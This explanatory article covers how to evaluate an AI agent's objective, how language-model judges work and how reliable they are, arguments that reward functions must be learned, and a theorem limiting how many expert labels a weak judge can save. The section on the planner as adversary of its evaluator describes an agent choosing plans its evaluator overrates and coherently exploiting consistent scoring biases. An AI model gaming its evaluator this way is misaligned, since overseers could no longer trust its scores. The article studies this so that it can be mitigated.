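# Evaluating an AI agent's objective when the evaluation itself takes intelligence, and how reliable language models are as judges

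## Objectives, evaluators and language model judges

An AI agent is a program that pursues some outcome by repeatedly observing its surroundings and acting. To choose between actions, it needs a way to tell better outcomes from worse ones. Sometimes a short program can do this. A few lines of code can check whether a chess program has won, because the rules define checkmate completely, as an attack on the king that no legal move can stop. But if an agent is told to write a sound research plan, nobody knows how to write a short program that checks whether the plan is sound. A person also needs much of the knowledge that went into writing the plan to judge it well.

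Developers now often give this kind of check to a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers are still studying how far to trust its scores, especially when the scoring model is no more capable than the agent or is the agent itself.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, explain why carrying out a plan is rarely practical as a routine way to evaluate it: experiments are slow and expensive, most open scientific questions have no digital simulator, and medicine does not allow trial and error. One of their research goals is to find an automatic way to rewrite the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. A good plan for this must specify when the rewriting should stop and how to make the trial runs cover a wide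 range of uses. A keyword search is not enough to judge whether a plan does either of these well.

Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that the result of a chess game is easier to evaluate than the strength of one move. But a program that plans ahead has to score unfinished positions, and the essay *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes two ways to do this. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, used a handwritten formula based on piece counts and some positional features. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used a neural network that had learnt to estimate how good a position was. Both scores only approximate the real objective, which is to win the game.

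### Objectives, rewards and reward models

An objective function assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. *AGI will have learnt reward models* sketches how a planning agent uses one. The agent observes, updates its picture of the world, generates candidate plans, predicts where each would lead, scores each prediction with the objective function, and carries out the plan with the highest score. This loop fits into a dozen lines of code if someone supplies the objective function. A fixed objective function tends to fail in an open world, where the agent's understanding of the world keeps changing.

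Reward is the number an agent receives for its actions. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, adjusts the agent so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. The reward may come from a simple program, as with the score in a video game. It may also come from a reward model, a neural network trained on examples, such as people's choices between pairs of answers, to predict what score an output deserves.

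A mechanised objective is a procedure that a machine can run to score outcomes or actions. Examples are the checkmate test, a trained reward model, and a language model with instructions for marking research plans. They differ in how much understanding the procedure has to contain. The evaluator is the program, person, reward model or language model that computes the score.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

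A system can have the wrong objective, an evaluator that computes the objective incorrectly, or an agent that doesn't pursue the objective. Any one of these failures can occur without the other two.

Suppose a laboratory wants plans that lead to discoveries, and defines a good plan as one that meets ten listed requirements. If the list leaves out cost, a plan can meet all ten and still be too expensive for any laboratory. The objective is then wrong, however carefully anyone applies it. If the list is fine but the evaluator ticks off "controls for other explanations" for a plan that merely uses the phrase, the evaluator has miscomputed a good objective. Even with a good list and correct scores, the agent may have learnt something else that went along with high scores in training, such as copying the structure of well-known studies, and it will keep doing so when that no longer leads to high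 scores.

The questions are easily confused, as in a well-known thought experiment where a very capable AI turns everything within reach into paperclips. Many readers conclude that people gave the AI the wrong goal. According to the entry on the story at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who originated the story, has since described a different lesson: people gave the AI some other goal, and its internal workings settled on an arbitrary one. In both versions the problem is the AI's goal, not an error in counting paperclips.

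Evidence about judges is mostly evidence about the evaluator, and it is best not to treat it as evidence about the objective. Goel and colleagues collected both kinds in one study. For the objective, they asked machine learning experts whether each requirement in their marking lists was necessary for a good plan, and the experts said yes for 84% of them. For the evaluator, they compared language models' verdicts with the experts' verdicts on the same plans and found a much looser match.

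### How a language model judge works

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The mechanics are simple. A program assembles a text that contains the task, the output to score, some instructions and a required format for the verdict. The model produces a reply, and the program reads the score off it. A prompt for the research plan above might run:

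> Below are a research goal and a plan for reaching it. In two or three sentences, explain where the plan is strong and where it fails. Then, on a new line that begins with "Score:", give a whole number from 1 (useless) to 10 (ready to carry out).

The verdict might read, "The plan measures documentation errors clearly, but it tests the method on only one tool and gives no rule for when to stop revising. Score: 5."

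A score of 5 from a language model judge means little without the prompt that produced it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the model, the marking criteria and the prompt template as a unit. Huyen compares three popular open-source tools that score "faithfulness", meaning how closely an answer sticks to the documents supplied with it. Their instructions differ, and one returns a number from 1 to 5, another 0 or 1, and the third YES or NO.

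The prompt above scores one answer by itself, which suits uses that need an absolute score, such as grading or supplying reward. According to Zheng and colleagues, this format can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift when a different model is the judge.

In the pairwise format, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematics, describes pairwise judging as central to collecting preferences. The number of comparisons needed to cover every pair of systems grows quickly, from 45 per question for 10 systems to 4,950 for 100. Since judges can favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

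A judge may also receive a reference answer, a worked answer to compare with the output it scores. An example in Zheng and colleagues' paper shows why this helps. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judged $295 correct, and in its explanation added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295. When asked the same question without seeing the assistants' answers, it got $280. The paper also tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt, 6 when prompted to solve the problem first, and 3 when given a reference answer.

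A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge applies one at a time. Goel and colleagues used ten requirements for each research goal and seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws". For each requirement, the judge had to list any guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violated. A requirement counted as met only if the judge listed no violations, and the plan's score was the share of requirements met.

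Papers differ in what they call a rubric. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, counts the official answer as part of the rubric, along with any criteria, and then removes these parts one at a time. Lin tested six judges on twelve questions from Taiwanese national examinations and measured the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between answers rather than between judges. This share was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the criteria, which is no real change. When the official answer was also removed, it dropped to 0.628 and the judges marked more generously.

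It would be rash to apply this to research plans, where a reference answer is only one of many acceptable solutions. Goel and colleagues found nearly the opposite there. Their trained models did only slightly worse when the grader had no reference solution, but considerably worse when it had no goal-specific criteria. Which part of the rubric matters most seems to depend on whether the question has one right answer.

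### Who judges whom

The most natural judge is a separate, stronger model, just as an examiner should know more than the candidate. Huyen explains that someone with access to a stronger model might still use a weaker one for the work because it is cheaper and faster. A firm can answer its users with a cheap model and have the best commercial model grade one percent of the answers. But this method can't be used for the strongest model, since there is no stronger one to judge it.

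A weaker judge is a separate model that is less able at the task than the model it scores. The argument for using one is that judging is easier than producing. Many people who can't write a song can tell whether one is good. Huyen calls it an open question whether this holds for models, and adds that many teams already use cheaper models to evaluate more expensive ones. A cheaper model isn't necessarily a weaker judge, though, because a small model that specialises in one kind of judgment may be better at it than a more expensive model.

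The judge can also be a near-copy of the agent. Goel and colleagues froze a copy of their model before training and used it as the grader, so only the agent changed during training. *PaperGym* (2026), another project on research plans, does the same. A frozen copy is no cleverer than the agent was before training, but it can have more information. In Goel and colleagues' set-up, only the grader saw the rubric.

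In self-scoring, a model scores its own actions. In Huyen's example, a model answers 30 to "What's 10+3?" and, when asked whether that is correct, replies that the answer is 13. Checking its answer helped in this case, but the misunderstanding that leads a model to an answer may also affect how it scores that answer.

Real projects combine these relations. Goel and colleagues used the frozen copy to provide the reward, a stronger model from another company to track progress during development, and 25 human experts for the final test.

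### How to tell whether a judge is right

Ground truth is the correct score, obtained from a source that people trust independently of the judge. For arithmetic, it is the correct answer. For a research plan, the best available substitute is usually a panel of experts, and a judge's measured accuracy depends on how one counts their votes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a judge whose verdicts matched those of at least one expert in 83% of cases and those of the majority of experts in 51%. A proxy score is a score that is easier to obtain and stands in for ground truth, usually a judge's verdict.

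*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from the social sciences between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects what it is supposed to measure. A judge that always preferred the first of two answers would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because its choice would not depend on the quality of the answers.

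The simplest comparison with ground truth is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It doesn't distinguish between accepting incorrect outputs and rejecting correct ones. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. If 90% of the outputs are correct, a judge that accepts everything has 90% raw agreement with ground truth, with a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero.

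The two rates also determine how far a judge distorts a model's measured accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation:

share accepted = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − true negative rate)

If a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, a model that is right half the time will appear to be right 60% of the time (0.45 + 0.15). A model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 84% of the time (0.81 + 0.03). The judge overestimates the weaker model's accuracy and underestimates the stronger one's, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24. Anyone who knows the judge's two rates can calculate a model's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy, but measuring those rates requires a sample with ground truth.

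Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random, in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each say "correct" 90% of the time. By chance, they would both say "correct" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "incorrect" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

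The same 85% agreement can be much further above chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a textbook example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17 (85%). One labels 30% abnormal and the other 45%, so they would agree on only 52% by chance, and kappa is 0.69.

In practice, judges often give one verdict much more than the others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that safety judges gave one label, such as "safe", so consistently that their raw agreement was high even though their reliability was low.

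Published gaps between raw agreement and kappa can reflect more than chance agreement, though. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions with human votes on the answers, corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance alone cannot explain a drop that large, because expected agreement would have to be about 71%, which is too high for a set whose labels are fairly evenly spread. The paper's raw figure leaves out cases that the human raters called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

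Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a variant that treats chance as each rater tossing a fair coin, so expected agreement is always 50%. The two raters who say "correct" 90% of the time score 0.70 on this variant instead of 0.17. It helps to look directly at their rejections, the rarer verdict. Out of 200 outputs, each rater rejects 20, but they both reject only 5 of the same ones.

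## Arguments that scoring an objective takes the agent's own understanding

All the measures of agreement above compare the judge's verdicts with a set of correct ones. A planning agent has to score futures that haven't happened yet, and nobody can give it correct verdicts on those. In *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), Beren Millidge argues that for most goals nobody can write the scoring rule in advance, so the agent has to learn the rule and keep extending it as its understanding grows. If he is right, developers can't rely on a small, fixed evaluator to keep a clever agent pursuing the intended goal.

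### Trying to write down "maximise paperclips"

Millidge argues against an old picture of advanced AI, in which a general planner maximises whatever fixed utility function (another name for an objective function) its designers give it. Such an agent therefore needs what Millidge calls a utility oracle, a function that returns a consistent value for any future the agent can imagine.

Scoring an objective can be difficult even when the goal is only a count, as with paperclips. The function's output is clear enough, since it is the number of paperclips in the far future, but the first difficulty is specifying its input.

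If the function reads the agent's observations, such as its camera images, the function's author has to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like through those cameras. The function also counts only what is in view. If an agent has made a thousand paperclips and turns away to fetch more wire, its score falls to zero, so it does best to stand still and keep looking at the pile. The agent also can't safely change its equipment, because if it adds an infrared camera or switches a camera off for repair, the same pile produces different data that the function no longer fits.

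The function could instead use the agent's internal model of the world, its running estimate of what exists and where. The estimate still includes the pile when the agent looks away, and the function still works with a new camera if the agent learns to interpret its images. But whoever writes the function has to know, before the agent exists, how it will represent a paperclip. In a neural network, that representation is a pattern of numbers that emerges in training without anyone choosing it. The pattern can also change as the agent learns, which Millidge calls an ontological shift. An agent that first represents the world as objects might later represent it as fields and particles, and a function that relied on the old representation of a paperclip would no longer work.

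One way around this, which Millidge discusses in a footnote, is to write the function in human concepts and translate them into the agent's representations. If the agent learns the translation from examples, the result is still a learned function, with an extra part that can go wrong. But the approach might make training examples easier to produce.

Millidge concludes that the agent has to learn its utility function. The function, u_θ(x), assigns a value to each state of the world x, and training adjusts the parameters θ until those values match a set of examples. The agent has to keep updating the function as its picture of the world becomes more detailed, or it will be able to tell apart futures to which the function assigns the same value. Developers can correct a learned function later with better examples, but it can also drift, because the agent's own experiences may change what it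 values.

### How much the argument establishes

Millidge admits to having no proof that a hand-written function is impossible. The argument is a thought experiment about one goal and two kinds of input, and it depends on the judgement that nobody could foresee a future agent's representations in enough detail. A good method for reading a trained network's representations would weaken the argument, because designers could then write the function after training, though the representations might still change later. Someone could build an agent with a fixed function anyway. Millidge expects that function to be garbled, and thinks the danger would depend on how much the garbling also damaged the agent's abilities. In board games such as chess, much of the difficulty disappears because the rules fix both the goal and the terms for stating it. But a program that plans ahead still has no utility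 oracle for unfinished positions, so it relies on an approximate score, as Deep Blue and AlphaGo did.

Coherence theorems seem to count against this argument. They show that an agent without consistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds C, a trader can charge it a fee to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, leaving it with C again and less money. According to the theorems, any agent that avoids this must act as if it had a consistent utility function. Millidge answers that perfect consistency takes more computation than any real agent has, and that an agent can protect itself by refusing to deal with a trader to whom it keeps losing. The theorems also don't show how to write the utility function down.

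The function doesn't need its own understanding of paperclips if it can use the agent's. If the agent already keeps an accurate count of them, a function that reads the count can be very small, because the agent has already done the hard work, such as telling a paperclip from a bent wire and keeping track of the ones out of sight. But the function will also repeat the agent's mistakes, so if the agent wrongly believes that a factory is making paperclips, the function will score the factory as if it were.

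### The planner as adversary of its evaluator

A learned function will be right about most futures and wrong about some, and a planner that looks for the highest score will favor the ones it overrates. Suppose an evaluator correctly gives 99% of plans scores from 0 to 9, but gives a 10 to the remaining 1%, which are worthless. An agent that carries out one random plan has a 1% chance of choosing one of these worthless plans. If it generates 10 random plans and picks the one with the highest score, the chance rises to about 10%. With 100 plans it is 63%, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100%. A test on randomly chosen plans would still show that the evaluator is 99% accurate.

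For this reason Millidge describes the planner as an adversary of its own evaluator. It is often easier to find a strange future that the evaluator overrates than to do the task well. Picking the highest-scoring plan is enough to cause this, even if the planner has no intent to fool the evaluator. The same search also finds errors in the agent's predictions, so even with a perfect utility function, a plan can score highest because the agent wrongly predicts a wonderful result. Training on a judge's scores can have a similar effect without explicit planning, and researchers have measured this effect in language models.

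Developers can partly remedy this by penalising plans that stray far from behaviour that already works. Millidge also suggests an evaluator that estimates its own uncertainty, and an agent that accepts a good plan instead of seeking the top score. If the agent with 1,000 plans picks at random from the 100 that score highest, about ten of which are worthless, its chance of a worthless choice falls from near certainty to about 10%. But it will usually miss the best of the genuine plans.

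Millidge finds the problem somewhat reassuring, because an agent that exploits its evaluator's errors would be acting on noise. Its behaviour would be incoherent and would not serve some alien goal, so the quality of the evaluator would limit how much the agent could achieve. This seems right for random errors, but less so for consistent ones. If an evaluator always overrates plans that sound confident, an agent can exploit that coherently and become very good at it.

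### The burning building and the language model

If nobody can write the function by hand, perhaps a language model already contains a usable version. A thought experiment in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) shows why this idea is attractive. Someone's mother is inside a burning building, and they own a device that brings about any outcome they can specify. They ask for her to be far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the request. The owner could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible burns, which is much worse than being rescued unhurt. Each correction leaves more outcomes to rule out. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description of all these judgements exists, since a human brain is finite, but it would be long.

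Goertzel (2023), in *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well*, reports that models such as GPT-4 were already good at judging described actions by common-sense moral standards, and decent at imagining how people with other outlooks would judge them. Since these models were far from general intelligence, Goertzel infers that ethical reasoning isn't one of the harder problems in achieving it.

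Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, goes further and argues that GPT-4 is on the way to supplying the missing function. His argument depends on people being able to use the function, since a model that merely understands human values might lie about what it knows or stay silent. GPT-4 gives a readable answer when someone asks whether an outcome is good, and Barnett thinks its answers are close in quality to an average person's. A planner could therefore describe each imagined future to such a model and use the reply as that future's value. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes, and he treats making an agent pursue the function as a separate problem.

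Barnett uses the burning building example to argue that average human judgement is a good enough standard, though it may seem a low one. The wish went wrong because it left out things any ordinary person would have thought of, and nobody needed a perfected morality to see that the explosion was a bad result.

Only the answers are readable, though. One participant in the discussion of the post objected that the computation behind them runs through an enormous number of parameters that nobody can interpret. The same participant pointed out that a planner could ask real people its questions instead, and the system would be at least as transparent. On that view, a language model's main advantages are that it is fast and cheap and can repeat a judgement exactly, but these don't help much if the judgement is poor.

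### Predicting values and phoning a stranger

Barnett's post was partly a criticism of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky, for not becoming more optimistic after GPT-4, and much of the discussion concerns what they had predicted years earlier. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent AI could obviously predict what people approve of, and that the hard part had always been making it prefer those things. He argued that the complexity of human values makes this harder, because developers have to get something complicated into the AI's preferences, and that better prediction helps only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had expressly denied in the post that he was saying these researchers expected AI not to understand people.

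The difference between predicting and preferring matters less for an evaluator than for an agent. A judge of research plans only has to predict the correct verdict, whether or not it prefers good research. The difference matters more when one model both acts and scores, because a model that can predict which plan people would approve of may still not act on that prediction or report it. One commenter also questioned the distinction, asking what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them.

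Another commenter reduced Barnett's proposal to a single program instruction that calls GPT and asks it what is good. This makes a very complicated goal short to state. Someone pointed out in reply that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers does the same. That wouldn't be progress, so the shortness of the instruction can't be what makes GPT-4 valuable. Anyone who claims it is valuable has to show how its answers would solve part of the problem.

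In *All of gallabytes's Comments + Replies*, the commenter gallabytes instead compared consulting a language model to calling someone as clever as the caller, with a direct connection to the caller's brain. A stranger on the phone doesn't know the background to the decision, couldn't absorb all of it, and is too slow to advise on every step. A language model inside the agent could use the agent's picture of the world and its reasoning so far, and work at the agent's speed.

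This is a fair answer to the phone analogy, but it doesn't cover every design. A judge that receives a prompt and returns a score is still rather like the stranger, because it has only the information in the prompt. If the prompt gives only the mother's new position, forty metres from the fire, the judge can't tell that she is dead. An integrated model can use all the agent's information, but it has the same weakness as the function that reads off the paperclip count. If the agent has wrongly concluded that the explosion did the mother no harm, the model starts from that conclusion too, whereas the stranger might have asked how she got out.

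### A proxy that a planner can exploit

Another reply accepted that GPT-4 supplies a value function but objected that it is still a proxy for human values. Developers train such models partly on human approval, so they tend to give answers that people would approve of, which aren't always good. The difficulty of specifying values has then moved into the training procedure. A supporter of Barnett could answer that GPT-4's judgements are sensible in practice and that later models will do better. But sensible answers to ordinary questions, like the 99% accuracy on randomly chosen plans, don't show what happens when a planner looks for the questions that the model gets wrong.

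Lauro Langosco thought the specification problem was still hard and unsolved, and suspected that Barnett was defining it differently from other people. The post does seem to set two standards. It describes the task as finding a function that an agent can safely optimise, but it also counts a function as adequate if it is about as good as a human. An average person's judgement is good enough to reject the exploding building, but it may not be when a planner searches millions of strange futures for one that the person would wrongly approve.

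More capable models don't automatically close this gap. One commenter under Barnett's post argued that the better a model's picture of the world, the less extra information it takes to specify any goal in that picture, whether it is what people value or a wrong goal. On this account, training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the training results, so the intended goal has to be simpler than its rivals. A better picture of the world may not change which goal is simplest.

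Participants also disagreed about whether ordinary human judgement covers the right subjects. One argued that a very powerful AI should have goals such as accepting correction and limiting its side effects, which aren't part of everyday human life. Another replied that people do write about these ideas, so a language model can learn them from text. That seems true of the concepts, but it gives less reason to trust the model's judgement of a particular plan. People have written very little about which side effects of an unprecedented plan would be acceptable, compared with how much they have written about what counts as a safe rescue.

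### Is checking easier than producing?

The arguments so far suggest that an evaluator needs roughly as much understanding as the agent it scores. However, Millidge grants in a footnote that verifying a property is often easier than producing it. If that holds for an agent's plans, a fairly weak evaluator might be enough.

It certainly holds for a filled-in sudoku. The grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each must contain every digit from 1 to 9. A checker goes through these 27 groups, makes sure that the printed clues are still in place, and is done. A child can do this for a puzzle that would defeat most adults. On larger grids the gap is wider still. The time needed for checking grows modestly with the size of the grid, while no known method solves every puzzle without the time eventually growing faster than any fixed power of the size. (Nobody has proved that a faster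 method is impossible. That is the P versus NP question, which is still open.)

The checker can verify an answer regardless of how the solver found it or how clever the solver was. A planner can't exploit the checker either, because every grid that passes is a correct solution. For sudoku, then, the evaluator can be far weaker than the agent and still score it correctly.

The research plan for rewriting software documentation is harder to check. Suppose the agent proposes to let a language model try the tools on 200 tasks, rewrite the documentation wherever the model fails, and repeat until its success rate on those tasks stops rising. Some checks are as easy as in sudoku, such as confirming that the plan includes a stopping rule and counting the tools it covers. But success is measured on the same 200 tasks that guided the rewriting, so the new documentation might just contain the answers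 to those tasks. To notice this, a checker has to think of another explanation for a good result, which is a skill people also need to design a good study.

Once someone has pointed out the flaw, confirming it takes a minute, and one serious flaw is enough to show that a plan is unsound. Showing that a plan is sound would require ruling out every possible flaw. The sudoku has a complete list of things to check, which is the 27 groups and the clues, but nobody has such a list for a plan.

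A rubric can make a research plan easier to check. If an expert writes down that the final test must use fresh tasks, a weaker judge can check whether the plan includes them. The judge still depends on the expert's understanding, now written into the rubric, and the agent may find a plan that meets every requirement but fails for a reason nobody listed. Mathematicians can go further by writing proofs in a language that lets a computer check every step.

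Trying something out can also help in evaluating it. Someone who could never design a phone can pick up a prototype and find it awkward to use. But a trial has to be practical, and its result has to be clear. Louis XV of France could offer plenty of money and status to anyone who could prevent smallpox, but there was no standard way at the time to test whether a treatment worked. He died of the disease in 1774. A planning agent often can't rely on a trial either, because it needs the score before it acts.

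An agent's evaluator has to judge any unfamiliar kinds of plan that the agent proposes. Millidge expects a learned evaluator to handle new situations about as well as the rest of the agent, since both use the same kind of network and training, but says it might do worse if good examples of value are scarce. Even equal ability might not be enough, because the agent could choose a bad plan if the evaluator scores just one too highly. A judge that reliably picks the better of two ordinary research plans could still pick a bad one from ten thousand.

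## A theorem on how much a judge no better than the model can save

A judge that makes mistakes can still save work if experts check some of its verdicts and correct for the errors they find. The judge might score 10,000 outputs and the experts only a few hundred. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when judging a task is about as hard as doing it, and the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, this method can save at most half the expert labels that would otherwise be needed.

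In their set-up, every output has a correct score of 1 or 0, and the judge gives it a proxy score of 1 or 0. A 1 could mean that an answer is correct, that a reply is safe, or that experts prefer it to a rival's. Three numbers describe the model and the judge together:

- b is the model's true score, the share of its outputs that deserve a 1.
- p is the judge's true positive rate on this model's outputs.
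- q is the judge's true negative rate on them.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

A judge inflates a model's score when it accepts an incorrect output and deflates it when it rejects a correct one. Incorrect outputs make up 1 − b of the total, and the judge accepts 1 − q of them. Correct outputs make up b, and the judge rejects 1 − p of them. The judge's bias, meaning the average proxy score minus the true score, is therefore:

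bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

For the judge in the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, the bias is +0.10 when the model is right half the time and −0.06 when it is right 90% of the time. The bias is zero when the model is right 75% of the time, because the two kinds of error cancel out.

This judge still ranks the models correctly, because it has the same p and q for all of them. But a judge's error rates can depend on which model it is scoring, and then the ranking can reverse. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 70 right. Model A gets 80 right and model B gets 90, and both are right on every question the judge gets right. The judge accepts answers that match its own.

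| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 90 |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 70 | 70 |
| Correct answers the judge rejects | 10 | 20 |
| Incorrect answers the judge accepts | 20 | 10 |
| Score from the judge | 90 | 80 |

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so when a model and the judge are both wrong, they agree and the judge accepts the answer. This happens on 20 questions for A but only 10 for B. B also loses more points for being right where the judge is wrong. A perfect model would score 70 here, and an exact copy of the judge would score 100.

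Dorner and colleagues prove that on yes/no questions this reversal is complete for any set of models that correctly answer every question the judge gets right. Real models don't fit that description exactly, but they show a milder form of the effect. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. When Meta's Llama-3 70B, which gets 79% of them right, supplied the answer key for the ten leading models of July 2024, their ranking changed a great deal but didn't fully reverse.

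The damage comes from mistakes that the judge and the models share. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that gave the right MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly, despite being much less accurate than Llama-3 70B.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Judges in this data overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Switching to another type of judge may not help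 much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev.

### Why high agreement doesn't prevent this

The judge in the table agrees with the truth on 70 questions for each model. Raw agreement counts the other 30 as errors but ignores their direction. For A, 20 errors add a point and 10 take one away, so the judge's score is 10 points too high. For B the counts are reversed, so the score is 10 points too low.

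A judge with raw agreement r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. It might overrate one model and underrate another by that much, so only a true gap of more than 2(1 − r) guarantees the right order. With 85% agreement, this is 30 percentage points. Leading models often differ by two or three points, and guaranteeing the order for a two-point gap would require more than 99% agreement on each model's outputs. This is the worst case, and a judge with 85% agreement may still rank models well, but we can't tell from the agreement figure alone.

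High agreement doesn't show that a judge's verdicts contain any information. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its outputs at random, the verdicts will match the true labels in 82% of cases. The bias is zero, and so is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Dorner and colleagues suggest reporting the average of p and q, which is 50% for this judge and would be 100% for a perfect one.

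### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

The repair is to measure the bias on a sample with ground truth and subtract it, a method that statisticians call prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large number N of outputs. Experts label a smaller random sample of n outputs, which the judge scores too. Then:

estimate = average verdict on the N outputs + average of (true score − verdict) on the n outputs

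Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers from model B. In a labelled sample of 200 answers, 178 are correct (89%) and the judge accepts 156 (78%). The judge's acceptance rate is 11 points too low in this sample, so we add 11 points to the 80% and get a corrected estimate of 91%, close to the true 90%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions would be exactly b. Given enough labels, it therefore ranks models correctly.

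How many labels are enough depends on the variance, which measures how much the estimate would scatter from one random sample to the next:

variance = Var(verdict) / N + Var(true score − verdict) / n

Judge verdicts are easy to collect, so N can be large enough to make the first term nearly zero. The second term shrinks only with more expert labels. For model B, this term alone is larger than the variance from using expert labels without the judge, which is 0.9 × 0.1 / n = 0.09/n. The difference between true score and verdict is +1 on 20% of B's answers and −1 on 10%, so the second term is 0.29/n, more than three times as large.

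To avoid this, statisticians mix the corrected estimate with the experts' plain average, giving the first a weight λ and the second 1 − λ. The variance is lowest at:

λ = Cov(true score, verdict) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(verdict))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the judge tends to accept correct outputs more often than incorrect ones. With this weight the estimate is never worse than the experts' average. If N is very large, each label is worth as much as

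1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and true score. A correlation of 0.5 lets 750 labels do the work of 1,000, and a correlation of 0.9 brings the number down to 190. For models A and B, ρ² is only 1/36, so the experts still need 972 labels. The judge that accepts outputs at random saves nothing.

No unbiased method can improve on this without extra information. To prove it, Dorner and colleagues treat b, p and q as three unknowns and apply the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical limit on how precisely any unbiased method can estimate an unknown from given data. The limit equals the variance of the weighted estimate. A verdict without a label only helps to measure the share of outputs that the judge accepts, and many combinations of b, p and q produce the same share. If a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers, for example, we need labels to tell whether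 the model is B, with its 90% accuracy, or one with 80% accuracy whose judge is perfect.

An older correction estimates p and q from the labelled sample, then uses them to infer the true accuracy from the share the judge accepts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this correction has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference, even when prediction-powered inference doesn't use the optimal weight. The correction divides by p + q − 1, which is close to zero when the judge is barely better than chance, so small errors in p and q become large errors in the result.

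### Why the saving stops at half

The main theorem concerns a judge whose agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score:

if 0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

A judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. An evaluation that needs 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, even if the judge scores a billion outputs.

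The limit arises because a good model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes at least as many can't single them out. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a judge agrees with the truth on 90% of them, so it makes 100 errors. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 incorrect answers and 100 correct ones. Every answer it accepts is then correct, but half of its 200 rejections are wrong, and only an expert can tell which. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge.

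The proof fixes the agreement and the model's score, then finds the split between false acceptances and false rejections that gives the highest ρ². Calculus leaves two candidates. If the judge accepts every incorrect output, as it did with A and B, ρ² is never above 1/9. If it rejects every incorrect output, as in the last example, ρ² can approach 0.5, but only when the judge's agreement equals the model's score and both approach 100%. When both are 80%, a label is worth at most 1.6. With a model at 90% and a judge at 80%, it is worth at most about 1.35.

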